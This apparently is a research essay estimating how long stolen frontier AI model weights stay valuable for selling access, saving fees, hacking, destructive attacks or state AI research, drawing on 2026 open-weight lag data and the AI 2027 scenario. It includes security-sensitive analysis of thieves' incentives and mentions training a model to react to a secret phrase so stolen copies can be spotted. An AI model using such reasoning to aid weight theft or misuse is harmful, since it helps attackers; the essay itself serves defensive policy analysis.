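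### Whether closed developers will pull away

Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Followers must increase their spending as fast to keep their relative disadvantage from growing. In the formula above, each doubling of that disadvantage adds 4.6 months to the lag if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or two months if the cost of catching up falls 60-fold a year.

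AI is also speeding up research at the frontier. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

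The public evidence for this acceleration is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from released models alone that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on unreleased models, which the published lags don't include.

Followers can use AI in their research too, but they have weaker models and fewer chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI might have to make each researcher about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of research, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Her estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a follower would struggle to get the same acceleration by hiring more people.

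Computing power may matter less than it seems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is only about 17 times the estimate for training Kimi K2.5. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum contributor worries that developers well behind the frontier may soon have enough computing power to build dangerous models. Another contributor replied that the most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

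Better algorithms shorten the lag only if followers get them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If Anthropic can keep its methods secret and use AI to find new ones faster, algorithmic progress could lengthen the lag instead.

Developers behind the frontier have kept up with an acceleration before. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, yet open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier in early 2026. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which other developers could copy. An acceleration that depends on running large numbers of AI systems as researchers would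 be harder to copy for developers who lack the chips to run them.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Even if the lag stays the same, the capability gap can grow. When the frontier improves at a steady pace, the gap equals the lag times the points the frontier gains each month. Suppose the frontier gains two points a month and open-weight models are four months behind, which makes the gap eight points. If both sides double their pace and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 16 points.

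For a thief who can't use closed services, the stolen model then stays ahead for the same four months but starts with twice the lead. If the value of that lead is proportional to its size in points and declines in a straight line, the theft is worth twice as much. A thief who needs the model for one task may gain nothing from the larger lead, unless neither model could do that task before.

The effect is larger if the followers can't speed up. The table assumes that the frontier begins to gain four points a month while open-weight models still gain two.

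| Months after the frontier speeds up | Gap in points | Measured lag in months | Months a model stolen that day stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 32 | 8 | 16 |

Four months after the frontier speeds up, the measured lag has not changed, because open-weight models have only just reached the level at which the speed-up began. But a model stolen that day has twice the advantage of one stolen before the speed-up, and keeps it for twice as long. If the advantage declines in a straight line, the theft is worth four times as much, an increase that the published lag does not reflect.

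The same thing happens with the length of task a model can complete. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and finds that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If task length doubled twice as fast for both and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about three. When a stolen model could complete a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model would then manage about four hours instead of about seven.

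If frontier models improve faster, a stolen copy loses its value sooner to a thief who can buy access to closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic already release a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days before reasoning models, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At the doubled pace, the stolen copy would after four months be 16 points behind the newest closed model instead of 8. Defenders who use the newest models would pull ahead of a criminal group's stolen copy just as quickly.

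The gap among released models showed no sign of growing by late summer. Mozilla reports that the best open-weight model was 5 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 1 September 2026, less than the average of 8 points from earlier in the year. But open-weight developers had just released several strong models, so the gap was probably near a low point.

### Forecasts of the lag

In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. It also quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap might be widening. On most measures, the lag has changed little in the eight months since then, but that is too short a time to test the forecast.

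Another part of Epoch AI's forecast already looks too cautious. Epoch AI wrote that using AI in their own research had helped frontier companies perhaps noticeably, but not in a "game-changing" way, and expected that to change over the next few years. METR's assessment of Anthropic came seven months later. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

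The most precise forecast was wrong. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, projected the day on which the lag would be zero. Raschka's measure, which uses a different index from the same testing company, put the lag at 93 days on that day.

Dborin himself had doubted the projection. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding, open-weight models had quickly gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other tests they had fallen slightly further behind.

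Other trends also suggest that the lag will shorten. If the time to catch up halves again, as Cloutier and colleagues found it had in each earlier period, open-weight models will need only about two and a half to three months to match the first leading model of the next period. Mozilla found that the length of the tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At those rates, the lag would disappear in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027.

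That projection is as doubtful as Dborin's. Copying and distillation help a follower only while there is a better model to learn from, so both should help less as the lag approaches zero. To catch up and keep pace, open-weight developers would have to make discoveries as fast as the closed companies, with far less computing power for experiments.

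## How long a theft pays for different thieves

If open-weight models keep taking four to eight months to match a closed model, a thief who copies a closed model on its release day and needs a month to get it running will be ahead of the free alternatives for three to seven months. How much that lead is worth depends on what the thief wants. Someone selling access has almost nothing to offer customers who can go to the developer instead, while a state that uses the model for research can keep what it learned long after the model is out of date.

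### Selling access or the weights

Banerjee argues that the developer would undercut anyone selling public access to a stolen model, though he allows that corporate bureaucracy might slow the developer's response if the model was not yet on sale. His argument is convincing for ordinary customers, but it doesn't cover customers who want help the developer won't sell. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026, it blocked the model's answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity and had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer most of those requests. Criminals who want that help can't buy it from Anthropic, so a thief selling an unfiltered copy would compete with free open-weight models instead, and could stay ahead of them for three to seven months.

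That market is probably small and dangerous to serve. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions with Fable 5 never needed the weaker model. A seller would also have to find criminal customers without attracting the police. Banerjee points out that a developer could easily recognise its own model behind an anonymous service, for instance if it had trained the model to react to a secret phrase. People whom Anthropic bars from its ordinary service can already buy access more cheaply from resellers who use fraudulent accounts.

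Selling the weights avoids the cost of running a service, but the buyer gets only the advantage that remains after the sale. Banerjee guesses that a country might pay $100 million or more. Suppose that open-weight models will match the stolen model six months after its release, that its advantage shrinks in a straight line until then, and that the buyer needs a month to get it running. For the buyer to recover $100 million, the advantage must be worth $48 million a month at release if the sale happens that day, or $133 million a month if the thief needs two months to find a buyer and agree a price.

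The buyer also can't be sure of being the only one, because the thief still has the file and can sell it again. Anyone who buys it could also publish it, which would end the advantage for everybody. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would be interested. Those countries tend to have good models of their own, so the richest buyers would gain the least from a stolen one.

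### Saving fees

At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of revenue to running costs, a firm that steals a model to avoid fees stops saving money after three months if prices fall 75-fold a year, and after 5.6 months if they fall tenfold. If the firm needs a month to prepare, it saves money for about two to five months, provided that it runs the model about as efficiently as the developer.

The price of Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly this can happen at the frontier. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at less than half of Mythos Preview's price, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported. At that rate, prices would fall more than 55-fold in a year. If a firm with access to Mythos Preview had stolen it instead of paying, and could run it for a fifth of the list price, its saving would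 have dropped from 80% of the original price to under 30% in nine weeks. This is only one example, and Anthropic may have set a high price for Mythos Preview because few customers could buy it.

If prices fall tenfold a year and preparation takes two months, a firm that uses a model heavily would save a total of only about half of one month's original bill by stealing it. If the theft and the engineering cost $10 million, the firm would have to be spending about $19 million a month on that one model to break even, and a company of that size would have a lot to lose from a criminal case.

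Some firms might want a stolen copy so that no provider sees their data. They can already get this privacy legally by running an open-weight model themselves, so their only reason to steal would be that the frontier model is more capable.

### Attacks and other misuse

Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, argues that a stolen model can still matter after a better one comes out. He accepts that newer models reduce a stolen model's importance in competition between countries. But if someone can use the stolen model to do something terrible, he sees little comfort in its developer having an even more capable one a few months later.

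He is right about the harm, because a stolen model can write exploits just as well after someone else has a better one. The better model can help indirectly, if defenders use it to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic tried to make this happen with Mythos Preview by giving it first to organisations that would use it to secure their software.

The group's advantage from stealing the model ends once a free model can do the same damage, because the group would then be equally dangerous without the theft. It ends sooner if defenders adapt before then.

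Suppose a group steals a model on release day and has it running after one month. An open-weight model matches it in month six, and defenders fix the weaknesses the group exploits in month nine. The group can do damage for eight months. Without the theft, it could have started in month six and done damage for three months, so the theft accounts for five months of damage. If defenders finish in month four instead, the group can do damage for three months, and the theft accounts for all of it because the open-weight model arrives after the weaknesses are fixed.

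If defenders haven't adapted by the time the thief's advantage ends, the danger therefore spreads from one group to anyone with enough hardware to run the free model.

How far defenders can adapt depends on the kind of attack. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports safety tests of the model, describes 250 attempts to exploit flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had fixed in version 148. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Fixing known flaws therefore removes some of a stolen model's targets, but the thief can still use the model to find others.

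Biological weapons are harder to defend against quickly. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview could give specific, useful information about known weapons and might save even experts a lot of time. But it thought the risk of novel weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. If that assessment is right, stealing Mythos Preview would have added little to the danger from novel weapons. A later model might add much more, and the harm from a single attack could be permanent. A group planning an attack needs enough time to finish before it loses access or somebody stops it, but it doesn't need a long lead.

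In hacking, open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, so a thief who starts using a stolen model a month after its release has three to six months before open-weight models match it. Nevo thinks that stealing a model might put an attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise be. This could be true for someone who would have had to build an equivalent model, but it seems too long for anyone who can run open-weight models. Those took only 14 months to match GPT-4, and more recent lags are shorter. His estimate would be more plausible if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing weights.

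### Speeding up AI research

A state could gain much more by using a stolen model to do AI research. Banerjee considers this the best reason to steal an unreleased model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the knowledge of how to build it would do little for China. He worried most about the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just as such models began to improve one another rapidly. China could then start the same process, and he thought any American lead would vanish.

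*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-1 makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In one week, the company improves its methods as much as it would in a week and a half without AI. If China stole Agent-1's weights, its own research could speed up by nearly as much.

The gain is the extra speed multiplied by the time the state has it:

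extra progress = (speed with stolen model − speed with substitute) × months of use

If a stolen model lets a state do research at 1.5 times its normal speed for six months, the state completes nine months' worth of research and gains three months. It keeps that progress after everyone else gets an equally good model, at least until rivals make or publish the same discoveries.

The gain is smaller than it looks for two reasons. The state's own models probably speed up its research already, so the stolen model adds only the difference. The scenario's figure also covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from using more computing power, which a stolen model doesn't provide, and the table assumes that this half continues at its usual pace.

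| Speed with stolen model | Speed with substitute | Months of use | Extra algorithmic progress | Extra overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 months | 4.5 months |

The last row is close to what happens later in the scenario, when China steals Agent-2, which triples the speed of algorithmic progress. All three rows assume that the substitute doesn't improve during the six months. If it catches up at a steady rate over that time, the gains are half as large.

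Even a small gain for the thief could matter to the country that was robbed. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years leaves time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one to two months means a race with no room for caution. A thief who gains a month and a half removes a quarter of a six-month lead.

### How much a stolen model would speed up research

The value of stealing a model for research depends on how much the model speeds up the thief's work, and the evidence changed considerably during 2026. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic calculated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still have to be tested in large experiments, which take computing power. Doubling the speed of progress would have required a productivity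 gain about ten times as large. If each doubling of productivity speeds up progress by the same proportion, those figures imply that Mythos Preview made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

In the first weeks, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic looked into them and found that they were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

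Speeding up one part of a researcher's work has a limited effect on their total output. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives the example of someone who spends half their time writing code and the other half on work that AI can't speed up. Even instant coding could at most double that person's output. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions in his analysis, so there is no settled way to convert a coding speedup into a research speedup.

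By autumn, the estimates were higher. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, gives 1.3 times. The result mainly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to harder research problems.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the scenario's, because METR measured overall progress. If algorithms account for half of progress and the other half kept its old pace, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the real acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If he is right,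 a model stolen in late 2027 could be worth far more for research than one stolen today.

But to get the same speed-up as Anthropic, a state that stole only the weights would need good substitutes for the company's researchers, internal software and computing power.

### Whether the thief has the chips

In *AI 2027*, Chinese companies have about 12% of the world's computing power for AI and are about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government brings the best researchers into a single project and moves chips to one site. By the time of the theft in February 2027, that site has 40% of China's AI computing power, or about 5% of the world's total if China's share is still 12%. A shorter summary of *AI 2027* instead gives the site 10% of the world's total, about as much as a single top American laboratory has.

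Neither number is a measurement, but the difference between them matters because a thief with half as much computing power has to run fewer copies of the stolen model, do fewer experiments, or both. Current Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai have computing budgets that are a small fraction of Anthropic's, so they start from a much weaker position than the scenario's national project. To match the scenario, China would have to take chips away from companies that now use them to serve customers and train their own models.

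Aschenbrenner thinks China might eventually build larger computing clusters than the United States, so he doesn't consider the chip shortage a lasting protection. He also thinks training secrets are currently more valuable to China than weights, worth as much as ten times the computing power or more. In 2024 he predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead of open models unless those secrets leaked. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind. Leaks may be part of the reason, but so may distillation and independent discovery, and we can't tell from the published lags how much each contributed.

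If a thief has enough chips and the stolen model speeds up research as much as METR estimates, the gain in the first row of the table is realistic. Without enough chips, even a model that transformed research at Anthropic might save the thief only a few weeks.

### Theft before release

A thief who steals a model before its release gains extra months of use when the model is most valuable. The table shows how many months the stolen model stays ahead of open-weight models, assuming the thief needs one month to get it running.

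| Lag in months | Stolen two months before release | Stolen on release day | Stolen three months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The difference in value is larger than the difference in months. With a six-month lag and a straight-line decline, a thief who steals the model two months before release gets about twelve times as much value as one who steals it three months after, because the earlier thief also starts with a larger advantage. A thief who can buy access to closed models gets one month of exclusive use in the early case and none in the others.

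A developer can hold back a powerful model for months, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's systems. In March, a data leak revealed that the model existed. On 7 April, Anthropic announced it but gave it only to selected partners, because it could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Ordinary customers didn't get a model of the same class until 9 June.

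That model was different from Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, with different safeguards. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so only Anthropic and its partners could use the exact model that a thief might have taken in February.

If someone had stolen the early version on 24 February and got it running a month later, the length of their lead would have depended on which other models they could have used.

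| The thief's alternative | When it became available | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, as one of Anthropic's partners | 7 April | 2 weeks |
| Fable 5, as an ordinary customer | 9 June | 2.5 months |
| GLM-5.3, if it matched Mythos Preview | Late August | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 7 to 8 months |

A hacker would not have lost the advantage in June, because Fable 5 won't answer the requests hackers care about most. For a firm that wanted programming help, however, Fable 5 was a complete substitute for the stolen model. These leads may be slightly overstated, since the early version was probably weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April.

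It isn't clear how typical this delay is. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that the major models spend months in internal use before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the period at weeks or months. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, longer than the seven months between the first stage of GPT-4's training and GPT-4's release. But it argues that companies now release models fairly quickly, mainly because of competition.

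The recent pace of releases supports Redwood Research's view. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5, according to its *System Card* (2026). A company that releases flagship models this often can't keep each one private for most of a year unless it holds back several at once. The seven-month figure for GPT-4 also overstates what a thief could have gained, because the model still needed further training to become a useful assistant.

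Companies have growing reasons to wait before releasing their models. AI Frontiers points out that a developer may not want to give competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 private partly for safety and partly to concentrate on research, and China steals it a month later. Faster progress also makes an early theft more valuable, even if companies don't wait any longer. If models improve twice as fast, a two-month delay hides as much improvement as a four-month delay did before.

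### States with their own developers

If a state can use its own companies' models a month before their weights come out, its lag is three to seven months instead of four to eight. Getting the stolen model running takes another month, so a theft on release day gives the state a better model than its own companies can provide for two to six months.

By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 in 64 days. If the Chinese government had stolen Fable 5.1 on 1 September and started using it in October, it would have had about a month before a Chinese company offered an equally good model for general work. Its advantage in hacking would have lasted longer, because Kimi K3.1 Pro only matched Mythos 5, the June model, in AISI's tests.

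A state can also gain some of a released model's abilities by distilling it instead of stealing it, but nobody outside the company can distil a model that only its own staff can use. A state's alternatives to theft are therefore weakest before release, which gives it a strong reason to target unreleased models.

Two scenarios that predict Chinese theft, *AI 2027* and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, both assume that China's leading developer is about six months or more behind when China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's unreleased model. If China were only two months behind, it would gain much less from the theft.

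States without serious AI developers usually have no better alternative than an open-weight model, so a stolen model stays ahead for the full three to seven months, but they have fewer ways to use it. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies regularly steal American training methods, which are of little use to Russia because it has no major AGI project. Such a state would get more use out of stolen weights for hacking or surveillance, which need fewer chips and researchers than building a new model.

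### One theft or several

A thief who can steal repeatedly doesn't have to worry much about any one model losing its value. Suppose the lag is six months, the advantage starts at A per month and falls in a straight line to zero over that time, and each stolen model takes a month to get running. A single theft on release day is then worth 2.1A. A thief who steals a newly released model every three months always has one running that is between one and four months old, and gains 7A over a year. Four separate thefts would be worth 8.3A, but here each new model replaces one that still had some value.

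The research gains also accumulate. A state that always had a stolen model and could do research 1.5 times as fast with it as with its own model would gain six months of algorithmic progress every year. It would still depend on the victim for each new model, but it might eventually use the extra progress to build its own.

Repeated theft may not be possible, though. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders expect to get perhaps one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. They have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its security anyway. Banerjee also says a thief might get only one chance, but he wouldn't be surprised if there were many, because security is hard.

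Axelrod and Iliev's model can help with this choice, even though it gives a thief little reason to save a stolen AI model. Here, the resource is the thief's way into the company. Suppose the best available AI model each year has a one-in-four chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 2. After a theft, the thief has only a 10% chance of being able to get in again the following year. As before, next year's gains count for 90% as much as this year's.

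If a thief's unused way in has an 80% chance of lasting the year, waiting for a valuable model is worth 5.7, compared with 4.4 for stealing whatever is available now. If the chance is only 30%, waiting is worth 3.2, so stealing at once is the better choice. A developer that keeps improving its security therefore pushes thieves to act early, when the model they get may be less valuable.

An outsider would also find it hard to know when the valuable model had arrived. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July 2026, although it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. If assessors with extensive inside access can only call that plausible, a foreign government would probably struggle to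 time a single theft well.

### Windows by purpose

The table brings these estimates together, assuming that open-weight models take four to eight months to match a closed model (four to seven in hacking) and that the thief needs one month to get the stolen model running. The row on saving fees uses OpenAI's 2025 ratio of revenue to running costs.

| Purpose | Substitute | Why the value falls | Window if stolen on release day | Window if stolen two months earlier |
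|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to ordinary customers | The developer's own service | The developer can charge less | None | At most 1 month |
| Selling access to people whom developers refuse | The best open-weight model | Open-weight models catch up | 3–7 months | 5–9 months |
| Selling the weights, if the sale takes two months | Whatever the buyer could use otherwise, here an open-weight model | The buyer's alternatives improve | 1–5 months | 3–7 months |
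| Saving fees | The cheapest equally good service | Market prices fall | 2–5 months, or none if running costs are high | 1 month of exclusive use, then 3–6 months of savings |
| Hacking | The best open-weight model with its safeguards removed | Open-weight models catch up or defenders adapt | 3–6 months | 5–8 months |
| A single destructive act | The best open-weight model with its safeguards removed | Open-weight models catch up or defenders adapt | 3–7 months, but the harm may be permanent | 5–9 months, but the harm may be permanent |
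| AI research by a state with its own developers | Its developers' best unpublished model | Its own developers catch up | 2–6 months, but the extra progress lasts longer | 4–8 months, but the extra progress lasts longer |
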